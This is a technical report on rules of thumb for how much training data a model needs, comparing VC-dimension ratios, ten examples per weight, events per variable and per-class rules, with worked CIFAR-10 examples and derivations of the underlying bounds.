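# How much training data a model needs for its complexity: rules based on VC dimension, weights and classes, and where they fail

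## What a minimum-sample rule claims

A minimum-sample rule is a rule of thumb for how much data is needed to fit a statistical or machine learning model. Most of these rules are ratios of the number of examples to some measure of the model or the task, such as ten examples for each adjustable parameter in a neural network, or 5,000 for each category an image classifier has to distinguish. People use them to plan data collection, to judge whether a dataset is too small, and sometimes to defend a sample size in publications. The rules developed in separate fields and do not all concern the same thing.

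In supervised learning, each training example consists of an input, such as a photograph, and its correct answer, called the label. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, so that the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. In a neural network, the parameters are usually called weights. The model class is the set of all functions the model can compute as its parameters vary. For the straight line y = a + bx, the parameters are a and b, and the model class contains every line of that form.

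Training error is the share of mistakes a fitted model makes on the examples used to fit it. Test error is the share it makes on new examples from the same source. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A low training error does not show that a model will do well on new examples, because the model could have memorised the answers. The textbook chapter *Generalization* compares such a model to a student who memorises past exam papers and may be unable to answer a new question.

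Measuring test error is the easier half of the problem. Practitioners hold back some examples as a test set and count the model's mistakes on them. *Generalization in Classification*, a later chapter of the same textbook, gives a calculation in which 10,000 held-back examples are enough to estimate a model's true error rate to within one percentage point, with about 95% confidence. A stricter calculation, which avoids large-sample approximations, gives roughly 15,000. Neither number depends on the model's size, because the model is fixed before it is tested. Training, however, searches a whole model class for a function that fits the training examples, and the more varied the functions in the class, the likelier it is that one of them fits by luck. Most rules for training data therefore include the model's complexity.

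Suppose we compute sin(2πx) at ten evenly spaced values of x between 0 and 1 and add a little random noise to each result. We then fit polynomials, curves of the form y = w₀ + w₁x + … + w_M x^M, choosing the parameters w that minimise the sum of squared distances between curve and points. Because the output is a number, we measure error by the typical size of that distance instead of the share of mistakes. A straight line, with two parameters, cannot follow the wave and does badly on both old and new points, which is underfitting. A cubic, with four, follows it well. A polynomial of degree nine has ten parameters, one for each point, so it can pass through all ten exactly. Its training error is zero, but it swings far from the sine wave between the points, and its test error is large. It has overfitted, matching the noise in the sample along with the pattern. Fitted to 100 points from the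 same source, a degree-nine polynomial stays close to the wave, so it is too flexible only for the smaller sample.

### Three promises

A "large enough" dataset can mean at least three different things, which this report calls closeness, stability and accuracy.

Closeness means that training error will be near test error. More exactly, for a chosen tolerance ε and failure probability δ, enough examples will keep the gap between the two errors, called the generalisation gap, below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Rules based on VC dimension are claims about closeness. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that a model class can shatter, which means label in every possible two-way combination. Straight lines in a plane can shatter three points but never four, so their VC dimension is three. Vapnik (1999), in *The Nature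 of Statistical Learning Theory*, called a sample small when it has fewer than about 20 examples per unit of VC dimension. Abu-Mostafa, in lecture slides for a course at Caltech, put the working minimum at ten examples per unit.

A small gap between training error and error on new examples doesn't mean that either error is small. A straight line fitted to a thousand points from the sine wave has a small gap but is still a poor model. The rule of ten examples per weight therefore comes with a condition. *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1989), which credits the rule to the engineer Bernard Widrow, ties it to a target of 90% correct answers on new examples, but only for a network that already fits its training examples well. For that target, the paper's theorem requires 95% correct on the training examples. It doesn't guarantee that any network of the chosen size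 can reach 95%.

Stability means that fitting the model to fresh examples would give much the same parameters. This matters when people interpret the parameters themselves. Medical researchers often use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of predictors into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and they read each coefficient as the direction and strength of a risk factor. They usually judge sample size by events per variable (EPV), which *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* defines as the number of events or of non-events, whichever is smaller, divided by the number of parameters the model estimates. The familiar minimum of ten comes from *A simulation study of the number of events per variable* (1996), by Peduzzi and colleagues, who judged it by the bias and precision of the coefficients. The degree-nine polynomial is an extreme case of the problem they were guarding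 against. Its largest coefficients are about a million, compared with about 25 for the cubic's largest, and they would change drastically with a new draw of the noise.

A model can predict well even when its parameters are unstable. If a dataset records each patient's height in both centimetres and inches, a fitting procedure can split the effect of height between the two columns in countless ways without changing the predictions. Neural networks have this property whatever the data, because swapping two internal units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes many individual weights but not the output. Nobody expects the individual weights of a large network to be reproducible, so parameter stability is of little use as a goal there.

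Most people take a minimum-sample rule to promise accuracy, meaning that test error will be low enough for the job. The per-class rules make this promise. Warden (2017), in *How many images do you need to train a neural network?*, suggested 1,000 representative images per class as a starting point. A 2016 rule of thumb for deep learning calls for about 5,000 labelled examples per class for "acceptable" performance, and 10 million or more in the whole dataset to match or exceed human performance. What counts as acceptable depends on the use. A model can be accurate even if its test error is not close to its training error. *Generalization* points out that the best deep learning models often do far better on their training data than on held-out data, and that users usually care about the held-out error itself.

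In practice, researchers don't always keep these promises separate. *Etiological study of pulmonary infections following solid organ transplantation* describes a prediction model built from 262 training patients, of whom 72 had a poor outcome, with 11 predictors in the final version, or about 6.5 events per variable. The researchers acknowledged that this was below ten, but argued that it cleared a minimum of five and so helped to limit overfitting in their machine learning models. Peduzzi and colleagues had tested how this ratio affects the stability of logistic regression coefficients, not overfitting in other kinds of model. *Predicting ICU Delirium with a Regularized Logistic Regression Model* lists both unstable coefficients and over-optimistic performance as results of having too few events, but evidence that a ratio keeps coefficients stable doesn't necessarily show that it limits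 overfitting.

The unit can also change when a rule is restated. FastML's *How much data is enough?*, a popular article, restates Abu-Mostafa's rule as ten examples per degree of freedom and then, for linear models, as ten per column of the data table. This changes almost nothing for a linear model, because its VC dimension is the number of columns plus one. For other models, the change can matter a good deal. Abu-Mostafa cautioned that extra parameters may add no freedom. For example, writing the slope of a line as the product of two parameters, rather than as a single parameter, raises the parameter count but leaves the set of possible lines the same.

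### The rules side by side

Developers of language models often quote another ratio, 20 tokens per parameter. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that the model reads and predicts. The ratio gives the split of a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text that leads to the lowest prediction error. It doesn't specify how high or low that error will be.

| Rule | What it counts | Original purpose | Promise |
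|---|---|---|---|
| 20 examples per unit of VC dimension | Examples against the largest set of points the model class can shatter | Marking off "small" samples, where a low training error guarantees little | Closeness |
| 10 examples per unit of VC dimension | The same | A working estimate of the data needed for training error to track test error | Closeness |
| 10 examples per weight | Examples against adjustable weights | Matching network size to data, with a target of 90% correct on new examples | Closeness, given a good fit |
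| 10 events per variable | Cases in the rarer outcome group against candidate predictor parameters | Trustworthy coefficients in logistic regression | Stability |
| 1,000 examples per class | Images in each category | A starting point for planning an image classifier | Accuracy |
| 5,000 examples per class | Labelled examples in each category | Acceptable performance from supervised deep learning | Accuracy |
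| 20 tokens per parameter | Pieces of training text against parameters | Dividing a computing budget between model size and text | None of the three |

### One dataset under the different rules

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, and 10,000 test images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Whether 50,000 images are enough depends on the rule and, for most rules, on the model. The table below uses two models. One is a linear classifier that separates cats from everything else. The other, from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), is a reduced version of the Inception image classifier and has 1,649,402 weights.

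| Rule | Applied to | Training images required |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 per class | Any ten-class model | 10,000 |
| 10 per unit of VC dimension | Linear classifier, cat or not | 30,730 |
| 5,000 per class | Any ten-class model | 50,000 |
| 20 per unit of VC dimension | Linear classifier, cat or not | 61,460 |
| 10 events per variable | Logistic regression, cat or not | 307,200 |
| 10 per weight | Network with 1.6 million weights | 16,494,020 |

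CIFAR-10 exactly meets the 5,000-per-class rule. A linear classifier on its images has a VC dimension of 3,073, one more than its number of inputs, so the dataset supplies about 16 examples per unit of VC dimension. That satisfies Abu-Mostafa's ratio but not Vapnik's. Logistic regression draws the same kind of boundary through the same 3,072 inputs, but a model separating cats from the other classes falls far short of ten events per variable (EPV), because EPV counts only the rarer outcome. The 5,000 cat images give 1.6 events per variable. Reaching ten would take 30,720 cat images, or 307,200 images in total, since cats make up a tenth of the dataset.

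For the network, the 50,000 images come to 0.03 per weight, about 1/330 of what the ten-per-weight rule requires. Zhang and colleagues trained it on these images, and it classified all of them correctly and about 86% of the test images, a generalisation gap of some 14 percentage points. That is a wide gap between training and test accuracy, but 86% may still be accurate enough, depending on what the classifier is for. The token rule doesn't naturally apply, since the network predicts one label per image rather than a stream of text.

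A per-class rule can require different amounts of data for the same images, depending on how they are labelled. CIFAR-100, a sister dataset of CIFAR-10, also has 50,000 training images, and each has both a fine label from 100 classes, such as "maple", and a coarse label from 20 groups, such as "trees". The coarse labels give 2,500 images per class, which is above Warden's 1,000. The fine labels give 500, which is half of Warden's figure and a tenth of the larger figure of 5,000. A rule based on the number of weights would require almost the same amount of data for either set of labels, because only the network's final layer needs to grow to handle the extra classes.

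### Where the examples come from

All of these counts assume that the examples are drawn independently from the same source as the data the model will be used on. Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Baum and Haussler built this assumption into their definitions. *Generalization* states that without it, or some other assumption linking old data to new, performance on the training set implies nothing about performance on new data.

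The "identically distributed" half is the reason for the word "representative" in Warden's rule. Warden once put a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, onto a robot and got poor results. The robot's camera had strong fisheye distortion and rarely framed objects well, whereas web photographs usually show them centred and undistorted. Retraining on pictures from the robot's camera improved the results a lot, and Warden concluded that a smaller set from the right environment beats a larger set from the wrong one. CIFAR-10 has a similar gap. Its truck class contains only big trucks, and Krizhevsky notes that pickups are in neither that class nor the automobile class. The test images come from the same collection, so even a perfect test score would not show how a classifier handles a pickup.

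What counts as one example depends on independence. Ten consecutive video frames of one cat contain far less information than photographs of ten cats, though a simple count gives ten for both. This problem is common in image classification, where practitioners often enlarge training sets with cropped, rotated or brightened copies of existing pictures. In Warden's experience, such copies are somewhat less useful than new pictures but still help. Random cropping raised the test accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' network from about 86% to about 89% without new photographs. None of the ratios includes a way to convert cropped copies into an equivalent number of new examples.

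## Examples per unit of VC dimension

VC dimension measures how varied a model class is without counting its parameters. N points can be labeled positive or negative in 2^N ways, and a class shatters the points if it can produce all of these labelings. The VC dimension, written d below, is the size of the largest set the class can shatter, or infinite if it can shatter arbitrarily large sets.

A ray classifier has one parameter, a threshold on the number line, and labels points to its right positive and points to its left negative. It can give a single point either label. Given two points, it can't make the left one positive and the right one negative, so its VC dimension is 1. An interval classifier has two parameters, the ends of the interval, and labels the points inside positive. It can give two points any combination of labels, but it can't do this for three, because no interval contains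 the outer two and leaves out the middle one. Its VC dimension is therefore 2. The VC dimension also matches the number of parameters in two examples from *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989). Classifiers made of up to s separate intervals have VC dimension 2s, and rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4.

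Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. They can shatter the corners of a triangle, but no set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If three of the points are in a row, no line can give the middle one a different label from both its neighbours. In n dimensions, the boundary is a flat surface called a hyperplane, and the VC dimension is n + 1.

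Straight lines cannot shatter three points in a row, but d is still 3 because they can shatter another set of three. Abu-Mostafa (2012) stresses in the textbook *Learning From Data* that one set the class cannot shatter puts no limit on d. To show that d is less than N, we must show that the class cannot shatter any set of N points. The VC dimension therefore depends on the best-placed points, however unlikely they are to occur in real data. Convex regions of the plane can shatter any number of points placed around a circle, so their VC dimension is infinite. If we scatter the points at random, many will fall inside the outline of the others, and convex regions can produce far fewer labellings.

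### From labellings to a bound

The growth function, m(N), is the largest number of different labellings that a model class can produce on N points. For rays it is N + 1, because the points divide the line into N + 1 regions and the threshold can fall in any of them. For intervals it is ½N² + ½N + 1.

| Model class | VC dimension | 3 points | 10 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rays | 1 | 4 | 11 | 101 |
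| Intervals | 2 | 7 | 56 | 5,051 |
| Lines in the plane | 3 | 8 | 92 | 9,902 |
| All possible labellings | | 8 | 1,024 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Lines in the plane produce every labelling of three points but fewer than one in ten of the labellings of ten points. The same pattern holds for every class of finite VC dimension d. The growth function doubles with each new point up to d points. Beyond that, Sauer's lemma limits it to a polynomial of degree d in the number of points N, and in particular to at most N^d + 1. The growth function of any class therefore either keeps doubling forever or becomes polynomial.

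The lemma has a short proof. Suppose a list of labellings of N points shatters no k of them. If we delete the last point from every labelling, each shortened labelling comes from either one entry in the list or two entries that differed only on the deleted point. The shortened labellings with two sources can't shatter any k − 1 points, because restoring the deleted point would then give k shattered points. So the longest possible list for N points is no longer than the combined length of the longest lists for N − 1 points with k and with k − 1. Repeating this step down to a single point gives the polynomial as a sum of binomial coefficients.

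Turning this into a bound on the generalisation gap starts with one function chosen before anyone looks at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its error rate on N examples differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²N). For M functions, the chance that at least one is off by more than ε is at most M times this limit. This is useless for most model classes, because they contain infinitely many functions. But functions that give the same labels to the training examples also make the same training mistakes, so the number of distinct labellings can replace M.

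There is a complication. Two functions can agree on every training example and still have different test errors, because test error depends on all possible inputs. The proof deals with this by imagining a second sample of N examples and comparing the error on the two samples. Only 2N points are now involved, and the class can label them in at most m(2N) ways. Substituting the second sample for the true test error weakens the constants, and the result is the VC inequality:

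P(some function in the class has a gap larger than ε) ≤ 4 · m(2N) · e^(−ε²N/8)

The gap here can be in either direction. If d is finite, m(2N) grows only polynomially in N, so the exponential term eventually drives the right-hand side towards zero as N increases. This takes more examples when d is larger.

### Where twenty and ten come from

Vapnik introduced the ratio of 20 with the word "say" and gave no derivation for it. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) repeats the number in a footnote. Both works use it to mark where a different training method becomes worthwhile. Above 20, one can choose the function with the lowest training error. Below 20, Vapnik recommended arranging several model classes in order of increasing VC dimension, fitting each, and picking the one with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for complexity, a method he called structural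 risk minimisation. He therefore expected people to go on learning from samples with a ratio below 20.

The ratio of ten can be traced to Abu-Mostafa's lecture slides. He replaced the right-hand side of the VC inequality with N^d e^(−N), which keeps the polynomial growth and exponential decay but drops the constants. When he fixed this expression at a small value, the required N grew roughly in proportion to d, and the slides give the rule N ≥ 10d.

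The simplified expression first drops below 0.00001 at N = 51 when d is 10, at N = 105 when d is 20, and at N = 165 when d is 30. These values are between five and six examples per unit of VC dimension, so ten per unit leaves a comfortable margin for this expression.

However, the constants matter a great deal. The exponent in the VC inequality is −ε²N/8, which is −N/800 for a tolerance of ε = 0.1, or ten percentage points. Using e^(−N) instead amounts to setting ε at about 2.8, but two error rates can't differ by more than 1. The plot supports the claim that N should grow in proportion to d, but not the number ten.

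### The rules inside the bounds

Abu-Mostafa's textbook also works through the full inequality for a model with VC dimension d = 3, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.1. The sample size N appears on both sides of the resulting condition, so the book solves it by iteration. Substituting N = 1,000 into the right-hand side gives 21,193, and repeating the substitution with each new value converges to about 30,000. The answer is about 40,000 for d = 4 and 50,000 for d = 5, so the inequality requires roughly 10,000 examples per unit of VC dimension.

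*The VC Dimension*, a set of lecture slides by textbook co-author Lin, tabulates the right-hand side for the same case. The table below adds a row for N = 30, the sample size given by the rule of ten.

| Examples (d = 3, tolerance 0.1) | Upper limit on the probability of a larger gap |
|---|---|
| 30 | 830,000 |
| 100 | 28 million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 billion |
| 10,000 | 120 million |
| 29,300 | 0.1 |
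| 100,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻³⁸ |

The limits in the first four rows are vacuous because they exceed 1, the highest possible probability. The limit rises at first because the polynomial grows faster than the exponential shrinks. The textbook calls 10,000 examples per unit of VC dimension "a gross overestimate" and puts the practical figure closer to ten. Lin also gives 10,000 for theory and ten for practice, and Chan (2020) goes through the same steps in lecture notes and also ends with ten.

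Part of the thousandfold difference comes from which version of the inequality is used. According to Vapnik, mathematicians raised the constant multiplying ε² in the exponent from 1/8 in 1968 to 1/4 in 1979 and to 1 in 1991. With the constant at 1 and a tighter polynomial, the same guarantee for d = 3 requires about 2,900 examples, or a little under 1,000 per unit, which is still about a hundred times what the rule recommends.

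Vapnik's own bounds make the comparison easier because they depend almost entirely on r, the number of examples per unit of VC dimension. We assume here that the model makes no training errors, and we ignore a small term that depends on the confidence level. One bound, which we can call relative because it tightens when errors are rare, then limits test error to 4(ln(2r) + 1)/r. Another adds a fixed allowance of √((ln(2r) + 1)/r) to the training error.

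| Examples per unit of VC dimension | Relative bound on test error | Additive bound on test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.60 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

At ten examples per unit, the relative bound is vacuous, and the additive bound guarantees only that a model with no training errors will be wrong at most 63% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. In *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, Burges (1998) calculated that, with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the additive bound also becomes vacuous below about 2.7 examples per unit.

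Twenty is close to the ratio, about 18.4, at which the relative bound first falls below 100%. Vapnik did not connect his figure of 20 to this ratio, which depends on ideal conditions. A training error of only 5% raises the bound at r = 20 to about 1.04. The confidence term also matters when d is small. With d = 3, 60 examples and 95% confidence, it adds about 0.29.

For the linear cat classifier on CIFAR-10, with about 16 training images per unit of VC dimension, the additive bound limits the generalisation gap to about 52 percentage points. This guarantee has no practical use, because only a tenth of the images show cats, so a program that always answers "not cat" is wrong just 10% of the time. The theory supports making the sample size proportional to the VC dimension, but the bounds don't single out ten or twenty times that dimension as large enough, and those multipliers come from experience.

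### Why the bounds require so much data

The VC inequality holds for every distribution of inputs, every rule that assigns the correct labels and every training method. It also covers all the functions in the class at once, though training ends with only one. Vapnik proved that a general theory of choosing the function with the lowest training error has to cover them all. The method is reliable only if the largest amount by which training error understates test error, across the whole class, shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Training searches for low training error, so it may well pick a function whose training error is misleadingly low.

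Each step of the proof also loosens the bound. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same limit for a function with a true error near 50% as for one with a true error near zero, although the measured error of the second fluctuates much less. The growth function counts labellings for the arrangement of points that allows the most, rather than for the points in the dataset. The formula N^d + 1 then overstates the growth function. For ten points and lines in the plane, it gives 1,001 labellings, but the maximum is 92.

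VC bounds can require many times more examples than a classical result does for the same guarantee. In 1933 Andrey Kolmogorov worked out, for large samples, how far the observed share of values below a threshold can stray from the true share, in the worst case over all thresholds. Vapnik checks his theory against this result, because the events "the value is below a" form a class with VC dimension 1. By Kolmogorov's formula, about 150 examples keep every observed share within 0.1 of the true share with 90% probability. The VC inequality in the textbook requires about 10,900, and Vapnik's improved version about 1,250.

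In this case, the general theory overstates the requirement by a factor of 8 to 70. But 150 examples is also fifteen times the number given by the rule of ten. With ten examples, Kolmogorov's formula gives a possible deviation of nearly 0.4 at the same confidence. So "decent generalization", the textbook's phrase for what the rule of ten delivers, cannot always mean a gap below ten percentage points.

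Knowing the training method helps as well. Blumer and colleagues give the example of learning what counts as a "medium build" from men's heights and weights, where the true definition is a rectangle spanning 150 to 185 pounds and 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet. The method draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so any mistakes fall in strips along the true rectangle's four sides. If each strip has probability ε/4 and contains at least one example, the total error is at most ε. The probability that N examples all miss a particular strip is at most e^(−εN/4). Summing over the four strips shows that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough, where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

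For a test error of at most 10% with 90% confidence, that comes to 148 examples, or 37 per unit of VC dimension. The paper's general theorem, which applies to any class and any method that fits the training examples perfectly, gives about 2,250 for the same target. The first number is smaller only because the calculation behind it uses the shape of the rectangles and the details of the method.

Abu-Mostafa's textbook defends VC dimension as a way to compare models. It reports, as a practical observation rather than a mathematical result, that the bound is about equally loose for different models, so those with a lower VC dimension tend to generalise better. If this holds, a practitioner can use d to choose between two models for the same dataset even when the bound is too loose to be useful for either.

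### What the lower bounds show

Lower bounds confirm that the required sample size depends on d, which a loose upper bound alone cannot establish. Blumer and colleagues proved that any learning method needs a sample proportional to d if it has to work for every distribution. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) later strengthened this result in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, proving that a method needs at least (d − 1)/(12ε) examples to keep its test error below ε with 95% confidence, even when some function in the class makes no mistakes.

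Their argument uses d points that the class can shatter. One point has nearly all the probability, and the others appear only rarely. Coin flips decide the labels of the rare points. Because the class shatters the set, some function in the class matches the labels however the flips land, and the labels already seen carry no information about the rest. No method can be expected to beat chance on the rare points missing from the training data. The only way to do better is to collect enough examples to see most of the rare points, and their number grows with d.

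For a test error of 10%, the lower bound is roughly 0.8 examples per unit, and Blumer and colleagues' general theorem shows that about 560 are sufficient. Ten examples per unit lies between the two, so neither result confirms or refutes that figure. In both results, the total number of examples grows in proportion to d. The lower bound applies only to the worst distribution, which changes with the sample size, and an actual dataset may be much easier.

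The number of examples needed also depends on the error of the best function in the class. If that function makes no mistakes, the lower bound grows as 1/ε, so reducing the tolerated error ε from 10% to 1% raises it tenfold. If it does make mistakes, because the labels are noisy or the class is too simple, Devroye and Lugosi show that the number of examples needed to get within ε of its error grows as 1/ε², so the same reduction in ε raises the number a hundredfold. A fixed ratio, such as ten or twenty examples per unit of VC dimension, doesn't account for the tolerance or the noise.

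### Hard cases

The VC dimension is the largest number of points for which a class can produce every labelling, but the class can still produce most labellings of somewhat larger sets. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many labellings of N points in d dimensions a hyperplane through the origin can separate. Such hyperplanes have VC dimension d. The count assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no d of them lie in a common hyperplane through the origin.

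Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. If a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, a slight shift puts the point on either side, and one labelling becomes two. Otherwise the new point can take only one label. Repeating the step gives

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. When N = 2d, the sum takes in exactly half of the binomial coefficients, so hyperplanes can separate exactly half of all the labellings. The change around this point is abrupt when d is large. With d = 100, hyperplanes can separate more than 99.9% of the labellings of 150 points but fewer than 0.1% of the labellings of 250.

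A perfect fit at two examples per unit is therefore weak evidence of a real pattern. If 6,146 images in general position, two per unit of the linear cat classifier's VC dimension, were labelled by coin flips, the classifier would have an even chance of separating them without error. At ten examples per unit, with d = 3 and 30 points, hyperplanes can separate only 872 of about 1.07 billion labellings, fewer than one in a million. A linear model that fits 30 such examples perfectly has almost certainly found a real pattern. This is a better argument for the ratio of ten than the VC inequality, but it covers only linear models with a perfect fit and doesn't give a figure for the test error.

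Burges describes a model that can meet any of the ratios and still predict no better than chance. His "notebook classifier" stores the labels of the first m training examples and assigns one fixed label to all other inputs. Its VC dimension is m. Suppose half of the data are positive, in random order. With ten training examples per unit of VC dimension, the classifier labels the stored tenth correctly and gets half of the rest wrong, for a training error of 45%. Its test error is 50%. The gap is five percentage points, far below the 63 that the additive bound allows.

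The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. It can reproduce any labelling of its training set, so its VC dimension is infinite and no number of examples would satisfy a rule based on examples per unit of VC dimension. Burges points out that it can still perform well. Infinite VC dimension rules out a guarantee that covers every distribution, but the classifier may be accurate on the data at hand.

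A model with a single parameter can have infinite VC dimension too. In an example that Burges credits to E. Levin and J. S. Denker, the model labels a number x positive if sin(αx) is above zero and negative otherwise, and α is the only parameter. Some value of α produces any chosen labelling of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. That value is π times a sum that starts at 1 and adds 10 if the first point should be negative, 100 if the second should be, 1,000 if the third should be, and so on. For the labels negative, positive, negative, this gives α = 1,011π. The three values of αx are then 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π, whose sines are negative, positive and negative. The same method works for any number of points.

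The same model cannot assign the labels positive, positive, negative, positive to the evenly spaced points 1, 2, 3 and 4. This is another case in which failure on one set of points does not limit the VC dimension.

A rule of ten examples per parameter would require ten examples for this model, whose only parameter is α. But the model could fit any labels on those ten examples if they were suitably placed. It can do this because α can have any number of digits, and each extra point needs about one more. A computer can store only finitely many digits, which limits the VC dimension. A finite class of K functions has a VC dimension of at most log₂ K, as Blumer and colleagues note, because shattering d points takes 2^d different functions. If α has to fit in 32 bits, the model has at most 2³² functions and a VC dimension of at most 32.

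Extra parameters can also add nothing to what a model can represent, as when a slope is written as the product of two numbers. Suppose we feed the output of a linear classifier, +1 or −1, into a second unit that multiplies it by one new parameter, adds another and outputs the sign. The second unit can keep the label, reverse it or give every input the same label. A linear classifier can already do all of these by itself, so the two new parameters leave the VC dimension unchanged.

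Few people work out a model's VC dimension before collecting data. Lin suggests the number of free parameters as a working approximation, with the warning "but not always". The approximation is exact for rays, intervals and linear classifiers, but elsewhere it can be too high or too low. Requiring a wide margin between the classes can bring a linear classifier's VC dimension far below its number of weights, and a neural network's VC dimension depends on the type of its units as well as the number of weights.

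## Examples per weight in a neural network

Baum and Haussler attribute the rule of ten examples per weight to Bernard Widrow's 1987 plenary speech at the first IEEE International Conference on Neural Networks in San Diego. They report that the rule seems to work fairly well in practice, and they offer a reason for the number. Their analysis suggests that a network with W weights needs roughly W/ε training examples to achieve an error rate of ε on new examples. That is ten examples per weight for an error rate of 10%, 20 for 5%, and 100 for 1%.

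At much lower ratios of examples to weights, a good fit to the training data is not evidence of learning. Widrow's Adaline is a single unit that outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, put its capacity at about two randomly labelled examples per weight, which is Cover's result from the previous section restated in terms of weights. Friedland, Metere and Krell (2018), in *A Practical Approach to Sizing Neural Networks*, apply a stricter standard, counting only the labels that a unit can store with certainty, and get one per weight. Ten per weight is five times Widrow and Lehr's figure, but their figure is for a single unit, and a network combines many.

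### From labellings to a sample size

Baum and Haussler analysed networks of linear threshold units, which work like the Adaline. Each connection has a weight and each unit has a threshold, and W is the total number of weights and thresholds. In this section, N is the number of units and m is the number of training examples.

Their argument starts by counting labellings. We arrange the units in order, so that each receives only the network's inputs and the outputs of earlier units. If the first unit has d₁ weights, a version of Sauer's lemma limits it to (em/d₁)^d₁ labellings of the m examples, where e is about 2.718. For each of these labellings, the second unit receives m known inputs, and the same lemma limits how many ways it can label them. Multiplying the limits for all N units gives a limit for the whole network. The product is largest when the units have equal numbers of weights,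 so the network can produce at most (Nem/W)^W labellings.

When m reaches 2W log₂(eN), this limit is below the 2^m labellings needed for shattering, so the VC dimension is less than 2W log₂(eN). A single threshold unit with W weights has a VC dimension of exactly W. The extra factor of 2 log₂(eN) allows for what the units might achieve in combination.

Baum and Haussler then put the count into a version of Vapnik's relative bound, which is why their sample size grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The result is that

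m ≥ (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε)

examples are sufficient, provided that the network gets at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of them right. The network will then have an error rate of at most ε on new examples, with a confidence of at least 1 − 8e^(−1.5W). Even with only ten weights, that confidence is above 99.999%.

The condition on training error is easy to leave out when restating the rule. If the target error is 10% and training error stalls at 8%, the theorem doesn't guarantee reaching 10%, however many examples there are. It can still guarantee 16%, because 8% is half of 16%.

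They also proved a lower bound for networks with a single hidden layer (one layer of units between the inputs and the output). In n dimensions, a flat surface can pass through any n points, and if the points are in general position, it touches no others. Two hidden units with parallel boundaries, one on each side of this surface, can therefore isolate those n points in a thin slice. A network with k hidden units can form k/2 slices, which together hold kn/2 points. In a set of kn points, the rarer label covers at most half the points, so the slices can hold all of them and the network can shatter the set. When k and n are large, kn is close to the total number of weights.

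The VC dimension of such a network is therefore at least about W. The network can shatter any set of about that many points in general position, whereas many shattering results require specially placed points. So for some distributions, any training method that uses fewer than a certain multiple of W/ε examples has at least a 1% chance of ending with an error rate above ε, even though some choice of weights would make no mistakes.

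Both bounds contain W/ε, and Baum and Haussler reached their suggestion by informally dropping everything else. They called the constant 32 "undoubtably an overestimate" but did not know whether the logarithm could be removed. One reason they thought the logarithm might be unnecessary in practice was Widrow's experience with the rule of ten. Their analysis therefore gives the rule only limited independent support, because the rule's success was part of their reason for dropping the logarithm.

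### A network with 1,000 weights

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and 50 threshold units, and the target error rate is 10%. Widrow's rule gives 10,000 examples. The theorem requires 320,000 × ln(16,000), or about 3.1 million, which is 310 times as many. The constant accounts for a factor of 32 and the logarithm for a factor of about 9.7.

A network with 18 inputs, 49 hidden units and one output has 981 weights, and the slicing construction shows that it can shatter at least 864 points. The lower bound for this network is only about 270 examples, far below both the upper bound and the rule of ten. The rule of ten lies between the two bounds, but so would many other rules, because the bounds differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

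For the 10,000 examples the rule recommends, the count of labellings gives an upper limit of about 2^10,408, which is more than the 2^10,000 possible labellings. The count therefore can't rule out that the network could fit any labels on a sample of that size. It can do so only from just under 10,500 examples. The network's real capacity may be much lower, because the count assumes that every unit can produce its maximum number of labellings whatever the other units do.

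A raw count of weights can also exaggerate how much data is needed when training removes most of them. Baum and Haussler considered methods that set as many weights as possible to zero. Suppose a network starts with 10,000 connections and finishes with 1,000 active weights in 50 units. Their result for this case requires about 6 million examples. If all the connections had stayed active, the original theorem would have required at least 31 million. The initial number of connections still matters, because there are many ways to choose which ones to keep, but it affects the requirement only through its logarithm.

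### How the type of unit changes the VC dimension

Counting labellings works because a threshold unit outputs only +1 or −1, so its weights affect the rest of the network only through the label it gives each example. Most later networks use units with continuous outputs, so a small change in an early weight can affect every layer after it.

The rectified linear unit, a common type, outputs its weighted sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Networks of these units compute piecewise linear functions. We can repeat the count one layer at a time, recording which units are active on each example. But the active units' outputs still vary with the weights, so the count for each layer must also include all the weights in earlier layers. Adding up the layers gives a total of order WL, where L is the depth, times a logarithmic factor. Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian (2019) proved that the VC dimension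 of such networks is at most of order WL log W, and constructed networks that reach order WL log(W/L), so the upper bound is nearly tight.

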